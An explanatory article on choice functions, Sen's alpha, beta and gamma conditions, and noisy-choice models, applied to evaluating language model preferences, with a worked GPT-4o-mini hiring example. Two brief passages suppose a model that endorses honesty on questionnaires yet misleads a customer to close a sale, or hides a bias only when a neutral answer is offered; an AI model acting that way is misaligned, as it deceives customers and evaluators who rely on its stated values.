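# Choice functions without orderings: evaluating the preferences of language models

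## Menus, choices and three meanings of preference

A choice function is a rule that specifies which option or options a chooser takes from each set it might face. Economists and philosophers use choice functions to study decisions without first assuming that the chooser ranks all the options.

Choice functions are also useful for evaluating large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, want to know what these models favour, such as which of two conflicting values wins or which tasks a model picks when given a choice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes the usual practice of collecting many choices, fitting one ranking to them and treating whatever does not fit as noise. An evaluator who starts from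 a choice function records the choices first, then asks whether a ranking fits them.

### Options, menus and orderings

An option is one of the things a chooser can choose. A menu is the set of options on offer in one choice. Take a person about to go out in the rain, with an umbrella, a raincoat and a jacket by the door. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, use this example (with a laptop and some keys thrown in) and suppose that the person likes the umbrella and the raincoat equally and would take either over the jacket. Three options make four menus on which there is anything to decide, and the person's choice function looks like this:

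| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| umbrella, raincoat | umbrella or raincoat |
| umbrella, jacket | umbrella |
| raincoat, jacket | raincoat |
| umbrella, raincoat, jacket | umbrella or raincoat |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a choice function C as one that assigns to each menu S a set C(S), which contains only members of S and is empty only if S is empty. This definition requires no assumptions about minds, so it applies to machines as well as people.

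Some choice functions return exactly one option per menu, while others return a set, as in two rows of the table. A set needs interpreting because the person will probably leave with only one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, follows the economist David Kreps in reading the set as every option the chooser would be happy to end up with. He ran an experiment in which 138 people chose from 50 menus of gift cards and could tick as many items as they liked. For 100 of them, some ranking exactly reproduces the choices that remain after removing at most 15 of the 50. In 83% of those cases, the best-fitting ranking had at least one tie. If people had been allowed only one choice per menu, they would have had to break those ties, and their choices would have shown preferences they did not have.

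A preference relation is a collection of comparisons of the form "the chooser considers x at least as good as y". The chooser strictly prefers x to y if the comparison holds only in that direction, and is indifferent between them if it also holds in reverse. The relation is complete if the comparison holds in at least one direction for every pair of options. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. An ordering is a complete and transitive relation, or in other words a ranking that allows ties. The person at the door has an ordering in which the umbrella and raincoat are tied at the top and the jacket is below them.

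A relation rationalises a choice function when taking the best options under that relation reproduces every observed choice. In symbols, C(S) must equal the set of all x in S such that x is at least as good as every y in S. The ordering just given rationalises the whole table. A different person might take the umbrella over the raincoat, the raincoat over the jacket, and the jacket over the umbrella. No ordering rationalises these choices, and the full menu has no best option, since each one loses to another. The person still takes something from the full menu, so a choice function can exist where an ordering does not.

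A failure of completeness differs from a tie because an indifferent chooser has compared the options and judged them equally good, while an undecided chooser has not managed to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that more information or reflection would resolve some of these gaps in exactly one way and could resolve others in several ways, but that some may never be resolved. Its example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

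### Measuring choices on a language model

An evaluator offers a menu to a language model by writing it into a prompt, the text the model responds to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a typical template. They described two states of the world, labelled A and B (one of their 500 outcomes was receiving a pet parrot), and asked the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. To parse a reply, a program finds the letter and looks up the option it labels.

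One reply is weak evidence, so evaluators vary the question and repeat it. Chawla and colleagues used four sets of 50 items, including jokes and the possible victims of a runaway car. They labelled the items in each pair with two random letters. They worded the question in four ways, two of which gave the model a role such as professional comedian, and showed the items in both orders. They gave the model each of the eight resulting versions many times. They then counted how often each item in a pair won, discarding replies that matched neither label and using only the final answer when a model wrote out its reasoning.

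The shuffling matters because models respond to an option's position in the list as well as its content. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), reordering the answer options alone made a Korean model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions. Showing each pair in both orders cancels such effects on average.

Averaging over both option orders can hide a model's bias towards one position, as Won, Jang and Kim (2026) explain in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* with the example of a student who always marks the first box without reading the question. If an examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student will score exactly 50%, which the examiner may mistake for balanced judgement. They gave nine recent models 18 dilemmas, with 40 answers to each. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws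 under each order, so its average showed no preference between the options. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same majority letter in both orders on every dilemma when run through a client that left it little room to reason, but on only 22% of them with reasoning switched on. Their simple remedy is to report, next to the average, the share of questions on which the majority letter stayed the same when the options were swapped. This share needs a baseline, because a truly indifferent model would give the same majority letter in both orders on about a third of the questions by chance.

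Repeating a question gives varied answers only if the sampling is random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. A model assigns a score to each possible next piece of text, and the probability of producing a piece is proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that "A" and "B" are the only possible answers and "A" scores one point higher. The model then answers A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100%. How often a model chooses an option therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model. Chawla and colleagues kept each model's default temperature and so obtained a probability for each option on each menu, which is a stochastic choice function. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, instead used deterministic decoding,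 which gives the same answer whether the top option leads by a little or a lot.

### What forced choice hides

The templates above are forced-choice questions, which require the model to name one of the options. This format keeps the data tidy, but it records a tie, an inability to compare and an unwillingness to answer all as preferences. According to Chawla and colleagues, models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. A refusal drops out of the data, but a random pick that names a valid label is counted like any other answer.

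Offering a neutral option can greatly change the preferences a model appears to have. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries, once on a four-point scale with no midpoint and once on a five-point scale whose midpoint was "no preference". A hierarchy of countries appeared on the four-point scale, but it vanished on the five-point scale because GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. Neutral answers are also common with other models and subjects. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to abstract questions about which of two values matters more, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%.

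The experiment on countries shows that the hierarchy depends on the answer format, but these neutral answers don't establish that GPT-4o is indifferent. A model whose training discourages it from ranking lives by nationality could pick the midpoint whenever one is offered and still favor some nationalities when a task has none.

Forcing a choice may also produce inconsistency, at least in people. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) made some subjects choose among real goods and let others defer the choice at a small cost. They tested the choices against the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who chooses x over y from one menu must never choose y from another menu that includes x. The supplement reports that 56% of the subjects forced to choose had no violations, compared with 72% of those who could defer. Some gap was to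 be expected, since a deferred choice cannot violate the axiom. Still, an evaluator who finds inconsistent answers under forced choice should ask how many came from questions the model would have skipped if allowed.

A better record keeps the cases separate. Karnysheva and colleagues allow four outcomes for each question: the first option, the second, "indifferent", and a separate code for an invalid reply. But their scheme counts a pair as a tie if the model's choice changes when the options are reversed, so a model that always picks the first item listed would be recorded as indifferent between everything.

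### Why pairs are only part of the picture

Nearly all the measurements so far used menus of two options. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but 2ⁿ − n − 1 menus of two or more. Five options give 10 pairs and 26 menus, because there are also 10 menus of three, five of four and one of all five. The 50 jokes give 1,225 pairs and more than a quadrillion menus, which is too many to test. Even pairs become hard to test in full. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs, so they used a program to select the most informative pairs to ask about.

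The missing menus would be harmless if choices from pairs settled choices from everything else. They need not. Suppose that someone takes the umbrella over the raincoat, the raincoat over the jacket, and the umbrella over the jacket. These three choices fit an ordering perfectly. Offered all three, the same person takes the raincoat. No ordering fits now, and a study confined to pairs would never have found out. (The person has broken condition alpha, one of the consistency conditions that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen studied.)

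The range of menus also determines how much a consistency test can detect. The person whose choices run in a circle passes the weak axiom on the three pairs alone, since no two options appear together on more than one menu. If the menu of three is added, the person must fail, because whichever option they choose from it, they have already rejected it in favour of another on the menu. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) explain in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* that if the data cover every menu of two and of three options, passing the weak axiom guarantees that an ordering rationalises the choices. This guarantee does not hold for an arbitrary collection of menus. Pairwise data can still expose a circle if the evaluator looks for circles directly, but they cannot show whether a third option changes the choice between two others.

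### Revealed, stated and dispositional preference

"Preference" has so far meant whatever relation lies behind the choices. Evaluators of language models use the word in at least three senses.

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from actual choices. If a model that can pick its own tasks keeps choosing debugging over data entry, it has a revealed preference for debugging.

Stated preference is preference taken from the model's statements about what it prefers or values. An evaluator obtains it by asking the model, for example, whether truthfulness matters more than privacy.

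A dispositional preference is a stable tendency to choose, speak and reason in favour of something across many possible situations. A single choice or statement is evidence of such a tendency but cannot establish it, because the tendency extends to untested situations.

Researchers differ on which preferences they call stated and which revealed. Mazeika and colleagues collected thousands of choices between A and B, yet they describe their method as mainly stated preference, since the model only reports which outcome it would prefer. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, contrast the principles a model articulates in reply to general questions with its decisions in concrete scenarios, and call the latter revealed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) rejects that label because the models in those scenarios never face the consequences of their decisions. In its own study, twenty models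 had to carry out the tasks they chose. It also defines revealed preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which is close to the third sense. A study's label is therefore a poor guide to its contents, and it is safer to check what the model had to do.

The difference matters in practice to an alignment evaluator. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model will deceive a customer to close a sale. A questionnaire measures stated preference, and a model could endorse honesty on every item and still mislead the customer when a sale depends on it. Inconsistency also matters differently in stated preferences and in choices. Someone who prefers the umbrella to the raincoat, the raincoat to the jacket and the jacket to the umbrella, and who will pay a few pence for each swap, can repeat the three swaps indefinitely and lose money each time. *AI Revealed Preferences* lists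 this kind of exploitation among the risks for AI agents without stable preferences. The risk comes from the trades an agent makes, so circular survey answers are at most a warning sign. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how it will behave in situations that no test included, which is a question about its dispositions.

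## Sen's consistency conditions and what each one tests

An evaluator who has recorded choices from many menus wants to know whether any ordering could have produced them. Trying every ordering is practical only for short lists. Five options have 541 orderings, counting those with ties, and 50 jokes have more than 10⁶⁴ even without ties. Amartya Sen's paper *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference* (1971) gives a few conditions that make this search unnecessary. Each condition compares the choices from overlapping menus, and together they determine whether an ordering fits the choices and, if none does, whether some weaker relation fits. When a condition fails, the evaluator also learns which menus conflict.

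### The three conditions

Let A and B be two menus with choices C(A) and C(B), neither of them empty.

Condition alpha tests whether an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed. If x belongs to C(B), and A is a subset of B that contains x, then x must belong to C(A). Equivalently, an option rejected from a smaller menu cannot be chosen when more options are added. The person at the door in the rain, who would take either the umbrella or the raincoat from the full set, passes. Both are still acceptable if the jacket is removed, and the umbrella is still acceptable if the raincoat is removed. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, describe a diner who fails. He chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies when he hears that there is also chocolate mousse.

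Condition beta tests whether options that tie on one menu are still treated alike when the menu grows. If x and y both belong to C(A), and B contains everything in A and more, then C(B) must contain both of them or neither. The person at the door passes again, because the umbrella and the raincoat tie as a pair and still tie when the jacket is added. A chooser can fail beta by being unable to detect small differences. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, points out that he may be indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar in his coffee for every n, but not between one microgram and ten million. Suppose a drinker who dislikes sugar is offered three cups, each slightly sweeter than the one before. She is happy with either of two neighbouring cups, but she can taste the difference between the first and the third, and takes the first. From all three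 she accepts the first or the second, since no cup tastes better to her than either of these. This violates beta, because the second and third cups tie as a pair but she accepts only the second of them when all three are offered.

Condition gamma concerns menus that merge. If x belongs to both C(A) and C(B), it must belong to the choice from A and B combined. The umbrella is acceptable next to the raincoat and next to the jacket, and it is acceptable when all three are there. For a failure, imagine an editor who ranks three poems and has room for two. She keeps both poems from any pair, but from all three she keeps only her top two. The third poem was acceptable next to the first and next to the second, and she rejects it from the combined menu. (Border gives this pattern of choices, though not the editor.)

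The editor has a sound ranking, but her choices fail gamma and beta because she does not take only the best option on each menu. An evaluator who asks a language model for its two favourites from every menu would see the same failures even if the model's ranking were sound.

### Which relation the conditions guarantee

Sen proved that if the number of options is finite and the evaluator has a choice from every menu, then alpha and gamma both hold exactly when some relation rationalises the choices. Any such relation must be complete, and it must be acyclic, meaning that strict preferences never run in a circle.

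Choices from pairs define the relation, with x at least as good as y whenever x belongs to C({x, y}). If the chooser takes x from a menu S, alpha implies that x is also chosen from every pair {x, y} within S, so x is at least as good as everything in S. In the other direction, if x is at least as good as everything in S, then x is chosen from each pair {x, y} within S, and applying gamma repeatedly to these pairs shows that x belongs to C(S). The chooser therefore takes exactly the best options. The relation has no strict cycles, because a menu made up of a cycle's members would have no best option, and the chooser always takes something. Conversely, if a chooser takes the best options under some relation, both conditions hold. An option that is best on a menu is also best on any smaller menu that contains it, which gives alpha, and an option that is best on two menus is best on the two combined,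 which gives gamma.

The theorem requires choices from every menu, or at least from more than the pairs and triples. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, while a ties with c and b ties with d. Every menu of three has a best option, so alpha and gamma hold on all the pairs and triples even though the preferences are cyclic. Testing these conditions reveals the cycle only if the menu of four is included.

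The coffee drinker's choices satisfy alpha and gamma, and her relation is complete and acyclic. It is not an ordering, because she is indifferent between neighbouring cups but not between the first and the third. An ordering requires beta, which is more demanding than gamma. If the data include every pair and every triple, an ordering rationalises the choices exactly when they satisfy both alpha and beta.

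Together with alpha, beta makes the relation "at least as good as" transitive. Suppose that x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. If the chooser takes z from {x, y, z}, alpha implies that z is in C({y, z}). Since y is also in C({y, z}), beta implies that she takes y from {x, y, z} too. If she takes y, the same reasoning applied to {x, y} shows that she also takes x. She therefore always takes x from {x, y, z}, so by alpha x is in C({x, z}), which means that x is at least as good as z. A similar argument shows that she takes x from any larger menu S in which x is at least as good as everything else. If y is any option she takes from S, alpha implies that y is in C({x, y}) along with x, and beta then implies that x is in C(S). Conversely, choosing the best options under an ordering always satisfies beta, because two options that tie for best are equally good, so any added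 option that is better than one is also better than the other.

An agent whose preferences are acyclic but do not form an ordering can lose money. Bossert and Suzumura show that an agent can avoid being traded in circles at a loss only if no cycle of its preferences contains a strict preference. For a complete relation, this condition is equivalent to transitivity. The coffee drinker will swap the first cup for the second, and the second for the third, since neither swap makes the coffee taste worse. Then she will pay to get the first cup back. An AI agent with choices like hers would satisfy alpha and gamma but could still be exploited if it accepts swaps between things it likes equally.

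### The weak axiom and path independence

The weak axiom of revealed preference combines alpha and beta into one condition. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 for consumers who buy one bundle of goods at given prices. According to Bossert and Suzumura, he hoped to remove the last traces of utility from demand theory. Border gives a version that also covers choosers who may take several options. If x and y are both on menus A and B, x belongs to C(A), and y belongs to C(B), then x must also belong to C(B).

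The weak axiom always implies alpha and beta, but the converse holds only when the choice from the pair {x, y} has been recorded. If x is chosen from A and y from B, and both menus contain both options, alpha puts x and y in C({x, y}). Beta then requires x to be chosen from B as well, which is what the weak axiom requires. Without the pair, a model can satisfy alpha and beta but violate the weak axiom. For example, it might pick only x from {x, y, z} and only y from {x, y, w}. The weak axiom rules this out, but alpha and beta don't apply because neither menu contains the other. An evaluator who draws menus at random could easily find no violations of alpha simply because few of the menus were nested.

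Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that, when the data cover all finite menus, the weak axiom holds exactly when an ordering rationalises the choices. *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem* (He, 2012) restates Arrow's version of the condition. When a menu shrinks and at least one of the chosen options remains, the choice from the smaller menu must be exactly the chosen options that remain. Sen's 1971 paper showed that, with the right menus, this condition is equivalent to several others, including the strong axiom, which forbids contradictions along chains of choices of any length. Pairs and triples are enough for the weak axiom to guarantee an ordering, because the pairs compare every two options and the triples rule out cycles.

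Economists have argued over the requirement that the menus include every pair and triple. A shopper can afford thousands of combinations of goods, and nobody watches her choose between exactly two of them. One critic considers such menus unlikely to occur in real life and instead makes assumptions about how larger menus combine. The objection has much less force for language models because the evaluator writes the menus. Fifty jokes make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, which is far fewer prompts than one for every possible menu. But a remark of Sen's, quoted by Border, still applies to language models: an axiom that holds on the menus somebody has checked is still an assumption about the others. A model that satisfies the axiom on every pair and triple might still violate it on a menu of ten.

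Path independence, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1973, requires that splitting a menu into groups, choosing from each, and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. In symbols, C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)). An evaluator assumes this whenever she finds a model's favourite by knockout rounds.

Every ordering yields path-independent choices, but a chooser can be path independent without an ordering, as the coffee drinker is. The editor is also path independent, even though no relation rationalises her choices. She ends up with the same top two poems however the poems are grouped for earlier rounds of choice. Brandt and Harrenstein report that path independence is equivalent to alpha plus the condition that removing only rejected options from a menu never makes a new option acceptable.

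An acyclic relation can violate that further condition. Suppose that x beats y, y beats z, and x ties with z. From all three, the chooser takes only x, because x beats y and y beats z. But if the chooser first compares x with y and eliminates y, nothing left beats z, so the chooser takes both x and z. Requiring strict preferences to be transitive removes the problem, since x would then have to beat z. Bossert and Suzumura call such a relation quasi-transitive, a requirement stronger than acyclicity but weaker than those for an ordering.

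### When the model can name only one option

Most prompts let a language model name only one option, which makes the conditions much simpler to apply. Beta applies only when a chooser takes two options from the same menu, so it holds trivially for single choices. Since alpha and beta together guarantee an ordering, an ordering then exists exactly when alpha holds, provided the evaluator has the model's choices from every pair and triple. The ordering has no ties because each pair has only one winner. If the evaluator also has the choices from all the remaining menus, gamma and path independence follow from alpha.

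*Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) uses a stronger version of beta that Sen also studied. If the choice from a larger menu includes anything from a smaller menu within it, it must include everything chosen from the smaller one. This condition can fail even when only one option is chosen from each menu, and Tyson shows that in this case it is equivalent to alpha. So a study that reports failures of "expansion consistency" in forced-choice data may be reporting failures of alpha under another name.

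Choices from pairs alone cannot violate alpha, because the only smaller menus contain one option. But suppose a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, and the evaluator then offers all three. The model has already rejected each option in one of the pairs, but alpha requires the option it picks from the three to be picked from every pair that contains it. Any choice from the three therefore violates alpha, and also the weak axiom.

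Any circle of more than three options includes three that form a circle of their own. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. The model must also choose between a and c. If it picks c, then a, b and c form a circle, and if it picks a, then a, c and d do. Either way, some menu of three will produce a violation. The circle of four that went undetected earlier depended on ties, which single choices do not allow.

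Alpha can also fail when the choices from pairs fit an ordering. With three options, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to make single choices from the three pairs and the triple. In six of them, all four choices fit an ordering. In another six, the choices from pairs form a circle, since there are two possible circles and three possible choices from the triple. In the remaining twelve, the choices from pairs fit an ordering but the choice from the triple contradicts it. A study that tested only pairs would detect the six circles but miss these twelve failures. A model that chose at random would pass alpha one time in four, so passing on a single triple is weak evidence of an ordering.

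### A hiring decision that breaks alpha

PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a benchmark that comes with a software package for analysing choices, reports a real violation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made routine business decisions such as routing a support ticket or approving a purchase. The job-screening task had five possible actions: reject the candidate automatically, put the application on hold, arrange a phone screen, arrange a technical interview or fast-track the candidate. Each prompt offered only two or three of them.

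One candidate had spent five years building data pipelines in Python at a mid-size financial technology firm. The candidate had no experience of distributed systems and no computer science degree, but had led a migration that cut processing delays by 40%. The instructions contained explicit if-then rules for each action, and the temperature was zero. The description of the candidate stayed the same while the menu changed:

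| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| hold, phone screen | phone screen |
| auto-reject, hold, phone screen | hold |

Alpha fails. "Hold" wins on the menu of three, and the menu of two still contains it, so alpha requires "hold" to win there as well. The model picked "phone screen". Beta holds trivially because the model names one action at a time. Gamma depends on two further choices, between auto-reject and each of the other actions, which the published example leaves out. There are four possibilities:

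| Auto-reject or phone screen? | Auto-reject or hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| phone screen | hold | gamma fails, since phone screen wins both its pairs and loses the triple |
| phone screen | auto-reject | gamma fails for the same reason |
| auto-reject | auto-reject | gamma fails, since auto-reject wins both its pairs and loses the triple |
| auto-reject | hold | gamma holds, but the pairs run in a circle |

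The first row looks the most likely for a candidate this strong. The pairs would then follow a sensible order, with the phone screen above hold and hold above rejection, and only the choice from the triple would conflict with that order. But no ordering fits any of the four cases, so the missing pairs do not affect the main conclusion.

PrefGraph calls this reversal a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The label goes back at least to John Nash, who used it for alpha in his work on bargaining. Researchers who study choice probabilities use the same name for a different condition, which concerns the relative odds of two options.

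For each candidate the benchmark used all ten pairs of actions but only five of the ten triples. The pairs are enough to reveal any circle, but the benchmark could miss a reversal like the one above if it occurred on a menu that was left out, either one of the other five triples or a menu of four or five actions. Still, only 120 of the 248,832 ways to answer the 15 menus fit an ordering, so a model that answered at random would pass about once in 2,000 attempts.

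### What a violation leaves open

The model's two choices together violate alpha. Picking "hold" from the pair or "phone screen" from the triple would have avoided this conflict, and alpha gives no reason to correct one choice rather than the other. To decide whether the candidate deserved a phone screen, an evaluator needs a standard from outside the data, such as what the employer wants.

For the same reason, passing alpha isn't evidence of good judgement. A model that rejected every applicant whenever it could, and otherwise followed any fixed ranking of the other actions, would never violate alpha. PrefGraph makes the same point about its own benchmark, where a model that always picks the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. Border describes a person so afraid of odd numbers that he prefers $2 to $1,001, and $1,001 to $1, but an ordering still rationalises all his choices.

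A violation may also involve no mistake, because forced choice hides ties. Suppose someone likes the umbrella and the raincoat equally and tosses a coin whenever both are available. Half the time, the coin will pick one from the pair and the other from the triple, so the person's recorded choices will violate alpha even though their preferences form an ordering. GPT-4o-mini may have ranked "hold" and "phone screen" equally, so a small change in the prompt could have changed the answer.

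If the choices do reflect different judgements, the choice from the pair may be more reliable because the question is simpler. Tyson's theory supports this. He studies choosers who have stable preferences but notice fewer of them as menus grow, so they accept options that they would reject from a shorter list. In one of his examples, a chooser values four options at 0, 1, 2 and 3. She accepts any of the top three from the full menu, but only the best once the worst is removed. Her choices violate alpha, and her mistake is accepting the options valued at 1 and 2 from the full menu.

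In other cases the larger menu is the better guide. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell a story by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant who is offered steak or fish and orders fish. When the waiter adds that there are also snails and frogs' legs, he switches to steak, because he takes these dishes as a sign of a good restaurant and would trust only a good restaurant to cook steak. He violates alpha, but neither order was unreasonable given what he knew at the time. Brandt and Harrenstein would blame the description of the options, since steak from a good kitchen and steak from an unknown one are different options. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, goes further and argues that nobody can judge a choice function consistent without referring to something beyond the choices,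 such as the chooser's aims or values.

PrefGraph attributes the reversal in the hiring decision to the model's tendency to drift towards the middle of whatever list it sees, since adding "auto-reject" made "hold" the middle option. This is plausible, but the model may instead be indifferent between "phone screen" and "hold", and two answers cannot rule that out. An evaluator could present both menus to the model many times, varying the wording and the order of the actions. If the model is indifferent and small details of the prompt determine its choice, it should sometimes reverse the other way, picking "hold" from the pair and "phone screen" from the triple. If it is drawn to the middle option, nearly all the reversals should run in the direction that PrefGraph found.

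## The view that a model has one ordering plus noise

Near-ties could explain reversals like GPT-4o-mini's over the job candidate, and many researchers explain most of a model's inconsistencies this way. They suppose the model has a single ordering of the options, usually derived from a numerical score for each, and that noise sometimes makes it choose a lower-ranked option over a higher-ranked one.

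One reason to start from this view is that it has described people's choices fairly well. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people give intransitive answers mostly about options they value almost equally, and that gross violations of transitivity are rare once the analysis allows for noise. The view is also compact, since 500 scores could summarise the choices from every pair of 500 options.

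### Three models of noisy choice

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a chooser's valuation of each option fluctuates. Each time the chooser faces a menu, the value of option x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher draw. If the draws are independent, then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

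where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If both variances are 1 and x has a mean one point higher than y, the chooser takes x about 76% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive weight v instead, and the probability of choosing an option from a pair is its share of the total weight:

P(x over y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

R. Duncan Luce extended this rule to menus of any size. The probability of choosing x from a menu S is v(x) divided by the sum of the weights of everything in S. Suppose that the umbrella has a weight of 6, the raincoat 3 and the jacket 1. Luce's model then gives these probabilities:

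| Menu | Umbrella | Raincoat | Jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella, raincoat | 67% | 33% | |
| raincoat, jacket | | 75% | 25% |
| umbrella, jacket | 86% | | 14% |
| umbrella, raincoat, jacket | 60% | 30% | 10% |

If this chooser picks once from each of the four menus, the picks will violate condition alpha 58% of the time, even though the weights never change. A few contradictory answers are therefore no evidence against the view. An evaluator has to estimate the choice probabilities and look for patterns that no set of weights could produce.

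The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the odds for pairs multiply. If the chooser favours the umbrella over the raincoat by 2 to 1 and the raincoat over the jacket by 3 to 1, the odds for the umbrella over the jacket must be 6 to 1. Thurstone's model is looser because each option can have its own variance, but it still rules out cycles of majority choices, since the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Luce's model also covers larger menus, and predicts that the odds for the umbrella over the raincoat stay at 2 to 1 whether or not the jacket is available. This is the relative-odds form of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it is stricter than alpha.

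*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies a score-free version of the view to models' judgements about which of two moral principles is worse to violate. This version requires a ranking in which the higher option in every pair is chosen with a probability of at least λ, a threshold between 0.5 and 1. At a λ of 0.8, the chooser in the table fails this requirement because it picks the umbrella over the raincoat only 67% of the time. At 0.5, only a cycle of majority choices can refute the view.

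### What softmax sampling guarantees

The way language models produce text seems to fit these models exactly. Suppose that a model must answer with a single token, the unit of text it produces in one step, such as the letter A or B. Researchers call the model's scores for the possible tokens logits, and the rule that turns them into probabilities softmax. If token i has the logit u(i), its probability at temperature T is

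P(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/T).

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that a chooser with fixed scores u(i) would have the same probabilities if it added noise T·ε(i) to each score and picked the token with the highest total. The ε(i) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which a draw falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)).

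To see why, suppose that token i draws ε(i) = t. It beats token j if ε(j) is less than t + (u(i) − u(j))/T, which happens with probability

exp( −exp(−t) · exp((u(j) − u(i))/T) ).

Multiply these probabilities together for all the other tokens, then multiply by the density of the draw t, which is exp(−t) · exp(−exp(−t)). The result is

exp(−t) · exp(−K · exp(−t)), where K = Σⱼ exp((u(j) − u(i))/T).

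The sum K runs over every token, including i, which contributes 1. Integrating over all values of t gives the probability that i wins. Substituting s = exp(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−Ks) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/K. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u(i)/T) gives the softmax formula.

If the evaluator ignores every reply except the listed labels, the choice probabilities follow Luce's model with weights exp(u/T), which is the Bradley-Terry model when there are two labels. So when a model answers a given prompt with one token, its choice can always be described as the label with the highest score after adding Gumbel noise to a set of fixed scores.

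But this does not show that the model has stable preferences, because the scores may change with the prompt. Suppose a model scores the umbrella's label one point above the raincoat's in one prompt, the raincoat's one point above the jacket's in a second, and the jacket's one point above the umbrella's in a third. At temperature 1, softmax fits each prompt exactly and the favoured option wins 73% of the time, but the majority choices form a cycle. No fixed score for each option could produce them, because the differences between fixed scores must add up to zero around a cycle, and here they add up to three. Any positive probabilities on a single menu fit the softmax formula if each score is the temperature T times the logarithm of the option's probability. Buchanan and Foster accept that the ranking within one prompt is transitive by construction, and that the question is whether rankings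 from separate prompts agree.

Gumbel noise is only one source of variation. It disappears as the temperature approaches zero, but changes in wording or in the order of the options can still alter the scores. If a model reasons before it answers, the text it writes first also affects the scores of the final letter. Only experiments can show whether one set of scores holds across prompts.

### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

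The best-known evidence that a model has one ordering plus noise comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, with the outcomes in both orders, and estimated a mean and a variance for every outcome.

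The researchers drew random triples of outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The fitted scores also became better at predicting the results of comparisons left out of the fit. Other results suggest that the scores are more than a summary of answers to one kind of question. Scores computed from the larger models' internal activity with simple linear formulas were nearly as accurate as the fitted ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

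*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) similarly found that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models generally satisfied transitivity. Every exception was a version tuned for chat or for following instructions.

The low rate of circles is weaker evidence for a single ordering than it seems, because most random triples from such a varied list contain easy comparisons. A model can rank a kayak above an asteroid strike without a refined system of values. Like all pairwise data, the results also don't show how adding a third option would affect a choice.

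Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that always picks A, or always picks B, whichever outcome the letter stands for, is expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over the two orders of the outcomes turns such answers into an even split, and this made the fitted scores predict other choices much better. That supports their reading, though the averaging also counts any effect of position as noise rather than as part of the model's preferences.

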